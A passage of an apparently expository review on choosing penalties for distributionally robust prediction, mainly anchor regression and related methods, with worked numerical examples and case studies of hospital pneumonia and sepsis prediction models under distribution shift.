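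This rule follows from a step in Rothenhäusler and colleagues' proof for random shifts. A shift whose mean square reaches the limit of the robustness set in every direction is the worst in the set for every predictor. A developer should therefore use the same γ whether the goal is the lowest average error under such a shift or the lowest worst-case error over the whole set.

In the running example, the mean square of A in training is 1, so the best γ is the expected value of t².

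| Expected squared shift | OLS (γ = 1) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal predictor | Best γ for that shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 | 4.43 |
| 20 | 12.11 | 5.65 | 5.00 | 4.82 |

OLS is the best choice if future shifts are as large on average as past ones. When the expected squared shift is between 2.2 and 12, γ = 5 is better than both OLS and the causal predictor. The causal predictor is never the best choice for a finite expected shift, but at an expected squared shift of 20 it is only 0.18 worse than the best anchor regression, so a developer who expects shifts of that size loses little by using it.

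The rule depends only on the shift's mean square. A shift that is always √5 or −√5 gives the same γ as a normally distributed shift with variance 5. The rule assumes that the developer does not know the shift's direction. If the shift were certain to be +5, the rule would give γ = 25 and an error of 4.85, compared with 3 for the targeted predictor described earlier.

### Guessing too low and too high

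Suppose the developer uses γ, but the expected squared shift turns out to be m. In the running example, the error exceeds that of the best slope by

4(m − γ)² / [(2 + γ)²(2 + m)].

If m is 5, a guess that is five times too low (γ = 1) adds 1.02 to the error compared with a correct guess, while one that is five times too high (γ = 25) adds 0.31. The gap grows with the size of the mistake. Guessing an expected squared shift of 1 when it is 20 adds 7.29, while guessing 20 when it is 1 adds only 0.99. The error added by guessing too low has no upper limit, but even an infinite γ adds at most 2, because its error is always 5 and no slope has an error below 3.

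A moderately wrong guess about the size of the shift can still improve on the standard predictors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate their method with a shift of 1.8, for which the best γ is 1.8², or 3.24, with an error of 4.24. For that shift, any γ between 1 and about 18.7 gives a lower error than both OLS (4.66) and the causal predictor.

A developer who is unsure about m should use the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if m is equally likely to be 1 or 20, the best γ is 10.5. The expected error is then 4.68, compared with 7.89 for OLS and 5 for the causal predictor. A safety margin is unnecessary because squaring the shifts already gives large ones more weight.

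The penalty should be based on the average squared shift, not the average size. If nine in ten new hospitals have no shift and the tenth has a shift of 10, the average size is 1 but the average square is 10.

| Predictor | Error with no shift | Error at a shift of 10 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 3.22 | 47.67 | 7.67 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 4.39 | 7.17 | 4.67 |
| Causal predictor | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

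OLS is the most accurate predictor in nine out of ten hospitals, yet it has the highest average error. The rule is hard to apply when large shifts are rare. A developer with records from ten such hospitals has a 35% chance of never having seen the shift, and would then have no reason to choose a large γ. CVaR anchor regression cannot help in that case either, since it can only give more weight to shifts in the training data.

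### Quantiles of the error

A hospital group may care less about the average than about keeping the error acceptable in, say, 95% of its hospitals. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, anchor regression can minimise that quantile directly. For a given value of A, the residual has mean R_A and a variance that does not depend on A, so the mean squared error is

E[(R − R_A)²] + R_A².

R_A² is the only part of the error that varies with A. Since R_A is normal with mean zero, R_A² equals its average times the square of a standard normal variable. That square is below 1.96², or 3.84, with probability 95%. The 95% quantile of the error across anchor values is therefore the anchor objective with γ = 3.84.

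The next table applies this result to the running example, with A normal with variance 1 instead of ±1.

| Quantile to minimise | γ | Slope | Error at that quantile | Same quantile for OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.81 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 1.42 | 4.15 | 4.42 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 1.34 | 4.32 | 4.93 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 1.23 | 4.54 | 6.17 |

A developer who cares about the median environment should use a γ below 1, which relies on the unstable relation even more than OLS does. Even the 99% quantile requires only γ = 6.63, and the resulting predictor is still far from the causal one.

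These values apply if future shifts have the same distribution as past ones. If a developer expects shifts with twice the variance, γ doubles for every quantile, to 7.68 for the 95% quantile.

The result also depends heavily on normality. In the original running example, A is always +1 or −1, so every predictor has the same error in both batches. OLS then minimises every quantile, so using γ = 3.84 would reduce accuracy without any benefit. In the bicycle-rental data, the best γ for the 90th percentile was about 2, close to the theoretical 2.71, but for the 5th percentile it was about 0.35, compared with a theoretical 0.004. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against setting γ from this formula in practice, because the relation between γ and the quantiles is more complicated when the data are not normal.

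### When the strength of a relation may change

Neither the worst-case theorem nor the rules above cover changes in the strength of an effect. For such changes, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest using a prior, which is a probability distribution over the strengths the unstable relation may have at deployment.

Their procedure starts with the features of a stable predictor. It simulates environments from the prior, adds the unstable feature that most reduces the average error across them, and repeats this until no further feature helps. They tested it on a simulated linear system with one unstable relation. They used normal priors centred on the relation's strength in training, with standard deviations from 1 to 4, and drew 1,000 environments from each.

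The predictor that used all features had lower average regret than the stable one when the standard deviation was below 3.1. But its maximum error was higher for every prior they tried, including the narrowest. The stepwise procedure had the same high maximum error as long as the standard deviation was below 3.3, because it judged features by their average performance. (Regret and error always rank predictors in the same order on average, so the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 probably comes from random sampling.)

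A simpler example shows how a prior can also set the weight of a feature. In the earlier system, Y = X + noise and Z = cY + noise. A predictor that uses X alone has an error of 1, and one that also uses Z, fitted where c was 3, has an error of 0.10 if c does not change. If c is instead random at deployment, with mean 3 and standard deviation s, the second predictor's expected error is 0.10 + 0.18s², which is lower than the first predictor's when s is below √5, or about 2.24.

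The developer can use the best linear predictor under the prior instead of choosing between these two. It reduces the coefficient of Z from 0.3 to 3/(10 + 2s²) and relies more on X. Its expected error is (1 + 2s²)/(10 + 2s²), which is below 1 for every s.

| Standard deviation of c | X only | X and Z, fitted at c = 3 | X and Z, weighted for the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
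| 3 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.79 |

If the standard deviation is 3, a developer who can only keep or drop Z should drop it, but giving it a smaller weight reduces the expected error by about a third. This advantage holds only on average, so someone who fears extreme changes should still use X alone.

### Holding out past environments

All these rules need an estimate of future shifts, and the obvious source is past environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend a form of cross-validation. The developer chooses a quantile, such as 90%, and splits the data so that no anchor value appears in both the training and test sets. The developer then fits the model with a range of penalties γ and picks the one that minimizes the chosen quantile of error in the held-out environments, averaged over several splits.

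The choice of quantile matters a great deal, because a developer who minimised the average held-out error instead would usually get close to OLS, however much the environments differ. Held-out environments are on average shifted about as much as the others. If k environments have independent shifts from one distribution, the mean squared shift of a held-out environment from the average of the others is k/(k − 2) times the mean squared shift of those others from the same average. This ratio is 1.67 for five environments and 1.11 for 20, so the average held-out error gives little reason to choose a γ much above 1.

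In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on his earlier paper, Bühlmann (2020) suggests two ways to choose γ. If the anchors are known to be external causes of the differences, γ should be the strength of the future shifts to protect against, relative to the shifts in the data. Alternatively, the developer can leave out one environment at a time and choose the γ that minimises the largest held-out error. He notes that this second approach assumes the new environment lies within the range of those observed, and he concedes that there is "no fully satisfactory proposal yet".

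Another drawback of minimising the largest held-out error is that the result depends on how many environments the developer has. If shifts are normal with variance 1, the largest squared shift has a median of 3.4 among ten environments and 6.1 among 50. Two developers with different numbers of environments would therefore tend to choose different penalties, even if they faced the same future shifts. Minimising a fixed quantile of the error instead avoids this problem, although a 95% quantile is hard to estimate from ten environments.

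With few environments, the choice of penalty can be erratic. The air-pollution test described earlier held out one season at a time, and in all 20 cases the procedure chose either no protection (γ = 1) or the largest penalty available (γ = 41).

A developer also has to choose γ together with any ordinary penalty on coefficient size. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, the best γ fell about tenfold when the ordinary penalty rose tenfold.

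Small environments limit how much protection a given γ provides, because of the sampling error in their average residuals. Londschien points out that, if every hospital has n patients, the effective penalty cannot exceed n, however large γ is. More precisely, the penalty is on average equivalent to one of

γ / [1 + (γ − 1)/n]

with unlimited data. If each hospital has 20 patients, a γ of 5 acts like 4.2 and a γ of 100 like 16.8. Someone who wanted protection equivalent to γ = 5 would need to set it to about 6.3.

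### Quantile risk and regret

The developer can also build the criterion into the training objective. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose minimising a chosen quantile of the error across training environments. This is less conservative than minimising the largest error. It may also be easier to specify that a model should work in 90% of environments than to choose γ. If the data are jointly normal and there are many environments, the solution is the same as anchor regression's with the γ that corresponds to that quantile.

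The two methods differ when some environments are noisier than others. Londschien notes that quantiles of the total error, like worst-case risk, can give extra weight to an environment just because it is noisy. Cross-validation that minimises the worst held-out error has the same problem.

Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem if the extra noise is only in the outcome. Agarwal and Zhang prove that minimising worst-case risk does not guarantee uniformly small regret across test distributions. Their own method guarantees this under suitable conditions, provided that each test distribution reweights the training data using weights from a specified family. Londschien notes that minimising regret does not fully solve the problem when the features are noisier in some environments, because the effect of that noise depends on the predictor.

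Regret also leads to a much smaller penalty. In the running example, suppose the developer knows only that |t| is at most T. For any slope between those that are best at t = 0 and at |t| = T, the largest regret occurs at one of these two extremes. Making the two regrets equal gives a slope of 1 + √(2/(2 + T²)), which corresponds to

γ = √(4 + 2T²) − 2.

For large T, this grows in proportion to T, whereas minimising the worst-case error requires γ = T².

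| Largest shift T | γ for worst-case error | Its largest regret | γ for worst-case regret | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 5 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 0.43 |
| 4.47 | 20 | 1.65 | 4.63 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.92 | 12.28 | 1.48 |

For T = 4.47, choosing the penalty by regret raises the worst-case error from 4.82 to 5.79 but lowers the error without any shift from 4.65 to 3.98. This is worthwhile if the limit T is a cautious guess that shifts will rarely reach. If errors above 5 would be dangerous, the developer should minimise the worst-case error instead.

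### A penalty for causal estimation

In *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, Jakobsen and Peters (2020) choose γ from the data without specifying a shift. Their estimator, PULSE, is the linear predictor with the lowest squared error among those in a confidence region for the causal coefficients. Roughly, it starts at OLS and increases γ until a statistical test no longer detects a correlation between the residuals and the anchors.

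PULSE is designed to estimate causal effects when the anchors are valid instruments. The instrumental-variable estimate can vary enormously between samples, and Bühlmann notes that its variance can be infinite. A finite γ reduces this variance but adds some bias. In simulations by Jakobsen and Peters, PULSE varied less and outperformed other estimators in several settings, including some with weak instruments. In his thesis, Jakobsen describes PULSE as a way to regularise the instrumental-variable estimate by its prediction error.

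PULSE is less suitable for choosing how much protection a predictor needs, because its γ depends on the amount of data. The table shows this for the running example, assuming a test for correlation at the 5% level and ignoring random variation in the sample.

| Observations | γ at which the test passes | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 (OLS) | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 1.04 |

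A larger sample makes the test more sensitive, so PULSE's estimate moves closer to the causal slope. This is appropriate for estimating a causal effect, but collecting more records from the same hospitals does not change the expected size of future shifts. If the expected squared shift is 5, the best γ is 5 whether there are 100 observations or 10,000, apart from corrections for sampling error.

### Starting from a tolerable error

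Sometimes a developer can say how much error is acceptable but not how large a shift to expect. In such cases, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, look for the smallest shift that would push a model's average error above a chosen threshold. They compare this to a classic argument about smoking and lung cancer, in which researchers found the causal link credible because only an unrealistically strong hidden confounder could have explained it away.

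In the running example, the reversed question gives a direct way to choose γ. The lowest possible error at an expected squared shift of m is 5 − 4/(2 + m). For a threshold y between 3 and 5, this reaches y when

m = 4/(5 − y) − 2,

and setting γ to this value keeps the expected error within the threshold for larger shifts than any other slope can. If the threshold is 4.5, the best γ is 6, and the predictor tolerates an expected squared shift of up to 6. OLS would exceed the threshold at 2.9, and the causal predictor would exceed it even with no shift. If the threshold is 5 or more, the causal predictor never exceeds it. The developer still has to judge whether shifts above 6 are plausible. If they are, no choice of γ meets the requirement, and the developer must accept a higher error or find better features.

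Namkoong and colleagues consider arbitrary changes in distribution and measure their size by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become easier to tell apart. If R is the cost of a case, such as its prediction error, the smallest divergence that raises the average cost to y is

max over λ of λy − log E[exp(λR)],

where the expectation is over the training distribution. The analyst needs only a sample of costs and a search over the single number λ. The distribution that reaches the threshold gives each case a weight proportional to exp(λR), so costly cases become more common.

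The result depends on how the analyst defines R. In the running example with normal A and a threshold of 8, if R is the squared error of each case, the smallest divergence is 0.20 for OLS and 0.07 for the causal predictor. OLS appears more stable, but only because its training error is lower and so starts further below the threshold. The distribution that raises its error to the threshold contains more of the cases OLS already predicts badly, which is very different from a shift in X.

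Namkoong and colleagues also allow R to be the expected error given the variables whose distribution may change. If A is that variable, the causal predictor's expected error is 5 for every value of A, so no change in the distribution of A can break it. OLS breaks at a divergence of 3.7, when the mean square of A reaches 10.75. An analyst who wants to compare how well predictors are protected against a particular kind of shift therefore has to define R in terms of the variables that will shift.

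One of their applications shows why testing on ordinary held-out data is not enough. They trained two classifiers, one with boosted trees and the other with a random forest, on 2015 data to predict whether people use healthcare services. The classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on new data from 2015, but their performance diverged sharply in later years. In both this application and a queueing problem, the designs that appeared most stable under the researchers' measure kept performing well under real and simulated shifts.

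High thresholds require far more data because the estimate then depends on rare cases with high costs. When costs follow an exponential distribution, the error of the estimated divergence shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, as long as the threshold is at most twice the average cost. At four times the average cost, the error shrinks only with the fourth root, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data instead of four. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this slowdown.

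## Whether future shifts resemble the shifts seen in training

The rules in the previous section assume that future shifts differ from past ones only in size. In anchor regression, a larger γ protects against larger shifts, but only in the directions in which the anchors moved the training data. A hospital group whose sites differ mainly in patient age could choose a very large γ and still have no protection when one site replaces its laboratory equipment.

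### A feature that never shifted in training

Adding one feature to the running example is enough to show the problem:

- X₁ = A + H + U₁
- X₂ = H + U₂
- Y = X₁ + 2H + V

A is still +1 or −1 in training, and H, U₁, U₂ and V are independent with variance 1. X₂ could be a laboratory value that reflects the hidden condition H but has no effect on the outcome. The anchor shifts X₁ but not X₂.

Anchor regression gives X₁ a coefficient of 1 + 2/(3 + 2γ) and X₂ a coefficient of 1 − 1/(3 + 2γ). The table shows the errors at deployment when nothing shifts (A is replaced by 0) and when a single variable is shifted by 3.

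| Predictor | Coefficients of X₁, X₂ | No shift | Shift in X₁ | Shift in X₂ | Shift in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.40, 0.80 | 2.44 | 3.88 | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.15, 0.92 | 2.73 | 2.94 | 10.40 | 10.40 |
| Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Causal | 1.00, 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 41.00 |

Increasing γ protects against shifts in X₁, as the theorem guarantees, but makes the predictor more vulnerable to shifts in X₂. The penalty makes the predictor rely less on X₁ and more on X₂ for information about H. If new equipment then gives X₂ readings that are 3 units too high, the predictions rise even though the outcome has not changed.

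Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020). If a predictor minimises the worst-case error over some set of changes to the features, and the actual changes all belong to that set, its worst-case error is no higher than the causal predictor's. If some of the actual changes lie outside the set, its worst-case error can be higher than the causal predictor's, even in a linear model.

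### The best achievable guarantee

The table relies on the fact that X₂ has no effect on Y, which an analyst could not learn from the training data. Because the anchor never moved X₂, the same data could come from a system in which X₂ raises or lowers Y and the confounding differs. The worst-case error after a shift in X₂ depends on which system is real, so the training data only partly determine it.

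Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how well any method can do in this situation. For each predictor, they take the largest error over all allowed shifts and all linear systems that fit the training data. The predictor with the smallest such error has the best guarantee those data allow. The analyst must supply a limit on the size of the causal coefficients, because otherwise the largest error can be infinite.

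In the example, suppose the effect of X₂ on Y is some unknown number α between −C and C. A shift u in X₂ then changes Y by αu and the prediction by b₂u, so it adds (α − b₂)²u² to the error. This is largest when α has the opposite sign to b₂ and size C. If the mean square of u is at most γ′, the quantity to minimise is

anchor objective + γ′(C + |b₂|)².

The next table uses γ = 5 for shifts in X₁ and C = 1.

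| γ′ | OLS | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Best achievable | Best coefficient of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 6.48 | 6.54 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 19.44 | 21.34 | 9.43 | 0.00 |

Anchor regression is optimal if X₂ cannot shift, but it has a worse guarantee than OLS once γ′ exceeds about 0.86. When γ′ exceeds about 1.7, the best predictor ignores X₂ and uses a slope of 9/7 on X₁, which is the anchor regression solution from the original running example. Its worst-case error still rises with γ′ because X₂ may affect Y in an unknown direction.

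Kostin and colleagues find the same pattern with any number of features. The best predictor gives new directions no weight when the shifts in them are large, and gradually uses those directions more as the shifts get smaller. The worst-case errors of OLS and anchor regression also grow in proportion to γ′, but generally faster than the best achievable error. These results cover linear models in which only the features shift directly, not the target or a hidden confounder.

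They also tested the idea on measurements of gene activity in single cells. For each of 28 target genes, the features were the activities of the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined unmodified cells with cells from an experiment that knocked out one of these three genes. The test sets mixed cells from the same experiment with cells from experiments on the other two genes, in varying proportions.

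When the test cells came only from the experiment used in training, anchor regression and DRIG did best. Once the test set included cells from the other experiments, both did worse than OLS. The predictor that allows for unseen directions did better than all three on those test sets, and its lead grew with the share of unseen shifts. This is good evidence that the direction of a shift matters outside constructed examples, although knocking out a gene is a more drastic and isolated change than most differences between hospitals.

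### When the confounder shifts

In the first table, the causal predictor has the lowest error after a shift in X₂ and by far the highest after a shift in H. Its coefficients are correct in both cases, but when H rises by 3, Y rises by 9, and the causal predictor accounts for only the 3 units that come through X₁.

With one feature X and one hidden confounder H, OLS always does better than the causal predictor after the mean of H shifts. Let β be the causal slope, p the effect of H on X, and q the direct effect of H on Y. A slope of β + q/p would make the prediction error independent of H. The OLS slope is β + ρq/p, where ρ is the share of the variance of X that comes from H, so it lies between the causal slope and β + q/p. If the mean of H moves by s, the mean squared error rises by q²s² for the causal predictor and by only (1 − ρ)²q²s² for OLS, which also had the lower error before the shift.

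In the confounder-shift simulation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal predictor did worse than OLS at every shift strength, even though the analyst knew the causal effect exactly. Anchor regression with γ = 5 did slightly worse than OLS after small shifts and better after medium and large ones. Shen and colleagues think that changes in variables other than the features are often unavoidable in practice, so the causal predictor's weakness should concern anyone who chooses causal coefficients for safety.

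Other changes favour the causal predictor even when they are small. Suppose a hospital starts to assign a treatment by lottery, so the dose X no longer depends on the patient's hidden condition H. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if even one of the possible changes to the features breaks this link, the causal predictor minimises the worst-case error, whatever the size of the other changes. In the original running example, breaking the link raises the error of OLS to 6.33, while the causal predictor's error stays at 5.

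### Beyond the observed range

In a linear model, data from a narrow range of X determine the slope everywhere. In a nonlinear model, a shift in a familiar direction can also cause problems if it goes beyond the range of the training data. Suppose patients in the training data received doses of up to 3 units and improved by one point per unit. At higher doses, the benefit might continue to rise or level off. Both curves fit the training data equally well, so no value of γ can identify the right one. The curves differ by 3 points at a dose of 6, so choosing the wrong one adds 9 to the squared error there.

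According to Christiansen and colleagues, if deployment values stay within the observed range, the training data need only determine the causal function on that range, provided the changes either leave the confounder's influence on the features intact or include at least one that removes it. Beyond that range, the analyst also needs an assumption that determines the function there. They prove that such an assumption is necessary when the class of possible functions is flexible enough. Their method, NILE, relies on the assumption that the function continues in a straight line beyond the data. In the dose example, it would predict a further rise, which would be wrong if the benefit levelled off.

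Another option is to widen the range. Christiansen and colleagues interpret data augmentation, such as rotating or recolouring training images, in this way.

Later work looks for a representation of the data in which the relations are linear. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, assume that the features are a nonlinear function of a few hidden variables. These variables and the target follow a linear model with additive shifts, like the one behind DRIG. Their method, CIRRL, has two steps:

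1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the features into a few numbers and reconstructs them. The training objective encourages the compressed values to follow a normal distribution within each environment.
2. Apply DRIG to the compressed values.

The autoencoder recovers the hidden variables only up to rescaling, mixing and a constant, all of which a linear predictor can undo. Sola and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor minimises the worst-case error over a bounded set of shifts, even compared with nonlinear predictors. To their knowledge, no earlier causality-inspired method had such a guarantee for bounded shifts in a nonlinear setting.

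CIRRL's guarantee requires that the autoencoder recover the right variables, that the function linking them to the features stay the same at deployment, and that the noise and shifts follow elliptical distributions. It also assumes that the features have unbounded support, so in theory no value lies outside the training range. In practice, a finite dataset has a largest value, and beyond it the network's output depends on how the network extrapolates. The training environments still determine which shifts the guarantee covers. CIRRL therefore extends protection against familiar shifts to some nonlinear problems, but it does not protect against shifts in new directions.

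Sola and colleagues trained models on single-cell data from 11,485 unmodified cells and ten experiments, then tested them on experiments that targeted other genes. CIRRL generally had lower errors than ordinary training and IRM, especially with a larger γ, and its performance levelled off above γ = 10. They did not compare it with DRIG on the raw features, so it is unclear from this test how much the learned representation contributed.

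### Specifying the shifts by hand

A developer could protect against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, instead of relying on the directions of past shifts. But as Shen and colleagues point out, a set large enough to include a distant shift in one direction also includes many shifts that will never happen, which makes predictions too cautious.

A developer can be more selective by naming the mechanisms that may change. In the two-feature example, suppose the developer knows that X₂ is only a measurement and expects new equipment to shift its readings by about 3. Adding 9b₂² to the anchor objective with γ = 5 reduces the coefficient of X₂ from 0.92 to 0.16. The error after that shift falls from 10.40 to 3.81, while the error without a shift rises from 2.73 to 3.59.

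Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use knowledge of how the data may change to test an existing model. The developer chooses which mechanisms may change, describes each change with a few parameters and limits the overall size of the changes. The method then uses only training data to search for the allowed change that most increases the model's average loss.

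In one example, a model predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order it for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. With no limits, the worst change is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is absurd. The extremes are more realistic if the log-odds of testing shift by the same amount for both groups, and by at most 2 in either direction. At the lower limit, doctors test 5% of healthy patients and 27% of sick ones, and at the upper limit 73% and 95%. Reducing testing harmed the model's performance more than increasing testing did.

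One could estimate the loss after each change by giving more weight to training cases that would become more common. Such estimates are unreliable when a few cases receive very large weights, and searching over them is hard. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss by

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + g·δ + ½ δ·Gδ,

where δ contains the parameters of the change, and g and G are the first and second derivatives of the loss at δ = 0. The training data are enough to estimate both. If the change simply makes a test more common, for example, g measures whether the model's loss tends to be higher for patients who had the test than for similar patients who did not. Efficient algorithms can find the maximum of this expression for a limited δ. The approximation is exact in a linear Gaussian version of the anchor regression setting, but gets less reliable for larger changes in other models.

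They tried the method on a classifier that identified gender from computer-generated faces, allowing changes to 31 parameters that controlled how common attributes such as baldness and lipstick were in different groups. The worst changes they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. One of them raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11%. This change reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random changes of the same size, so an average over random changes would have understated the risk. When they allowed changes four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

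The search can only find problems caused by shifts that the developer thought to include. It requires data on the variables whose mechanisms may change, so it could not directly represent a new camera that alters the images. Thams and colleagues warn that a small worst-case loss can create false confidence if the specified shifts omit important real ones.

### Checking whether past differences are a fair guide

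The number of training environments gives a first indication of how many kinds of shift the training data covers. Five hospitals can differ in their average feature values in at most four independent directions, so with 20 features there are at least 16 independent directions in which the averages never differed. Differences in variance may reveal more directions, which DRIG can use. But if a few common causes move the features together, four directions may cover most of the shifts that occur.

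A developer can check this by leaving out one hospital at a time, putting the features on a common scale, and measuring how much of that hospital's difference in averages lies outside the directions in which the other hospitals differ. For example, if the other hospitals differ only in X₁ and the held-out one differs from them by 1 in X₁ and 2 in X₂, four fifths of its squared difference is in a new direction. The measurement needs a correction for small hospitals, because sampling error also produces apparent differences in new directions.

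Comparing anchor regression with OLS on the held-out hospitals also helps. If a larger γ increases the error even in the hospitals that differ most from the others, the shifts probably include directions or mechanisms the anchors do not cover. Good results on held-out hospitals are weaker evidence about the future, because a change that affects all hospitals at once, such as a new treatment guideline, may not resemble any past difference between them.

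Unlabelled data from the new setting provide more direct evidence. Kostin and colleagues note that the mean squares and products of the features there give an upper limit on the shift in every direction. A developer can therefore see that X₂ has moved before any outcomes are known, but cannot tell from the features alone whether a relation with a hidden confounder has changed. In the lottery example, the distribution of X could stay the same while the error of OLS rose from 3.67 to 6.33. Detecting this rise of 2.67 requires outcomes, but 100 would usually be enough, because the measured error would then have a standard error of only about 0.5 if nothing had changed.

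The reasons for past differences also matter. If hospitals differed because they served different populations, those differences are relevant to opening a new site but much less relevant to replacing laboratory equipment. To prepare for an equipment change, the developer could look for a hospital that has already made one and add its data from before and after the change as separate environments.

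In the two-feature example, suppose the training data also included shifts of +1 and −1 in X₂, independent of A, and the developer recorded them as a second anchor. Anchor regression with γ = 5 would then give X₂ a coefficient of 0.25 instead of 0.92. The model's error after a shift of 3 in X₂ would be 3.94 instead of 10.40. The developer would not need to know in advance whether X₂ affects Y.

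## Evidence from hospital prediction models

Hospital records contain doctors' decisions as well as patients' conditions, so a model trained on them learns both. If a hospital changes its rules, or another hospital adopts the model, the decisions may change even though the biology of disease stays the same.

### How hospital practice enters the data

The best-known example is the pneumonia model from the section on full invariance, which rated patients with asthma as low risk because they usually went straight to intensive care. It came from a mid-1990s research project that compared ways to predict which patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pattern was real, because intensive care was so effective that these patients' death rate fell below average. A conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications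 Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner and seek care faster.

Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma have a 20% risk of dying without intensive care and a 6% risk with it, and 90% of them receive it. Their observed death rate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%. A model trained on these data would predict a 7.4% risk of death for a new patient with asthma, but if the hospital sent the patient home because of this prediction, the risk would be 20%.

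Removing asthma from the model would raise the predicted risk to about 10%, still only half the true value. Subbaswamy and colleagues draw a causal graph for this example in which the unstable relation is between asthma and admission to intensive care. They point out that if the data recorded who went to intensive care, a developer could use asthma and admission together as stable predictors. The model could then estimate the risk without intensive care, which is 20% here. However, this estimate would come from the few asthma patients who did not go to intensive care, and it would be too low if doctors had withheld intensive care only from the mildest cases.

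The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could see and correct the coefficient. They could not tell what else the neural networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

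Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a model that lets a reader plot how each feature affects the predicted risk. The plots showed that patients without a blood urea nitrogen test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care.

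Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded value between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever entered the data had used zero to mean a normal rate, which covered everything in this range. A hospital that recorded actual heart rates would therefore give the model values absent from its training data for most patients. This shift is in a new direction, and comparing hospitals with the same coding rule would not have revealed it.

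### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

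Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

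Part of this gap arises because Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two AUROC values therefore describe different prediction tasks, and the drop between them does not measure distribution shift alone.

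The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model partly predicts what doctors have already concluded. How well this predictor works at another hospital depends on when doctors there prescribe. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUROC in other external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is in line with its advertised performance.

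In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which addressed some of these criticisms and let each hospital refit the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
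|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first version's AUROC for the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But all four health systems had refitted the second version before using it, so the study cannot show how well it works without local data or how much of the improvement came from refitting.

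Even after refitting, the sites needed very different alert thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan's lower AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model fits badly there, because specialist centres treat more complex patients, whose sepsis is harder to predict.

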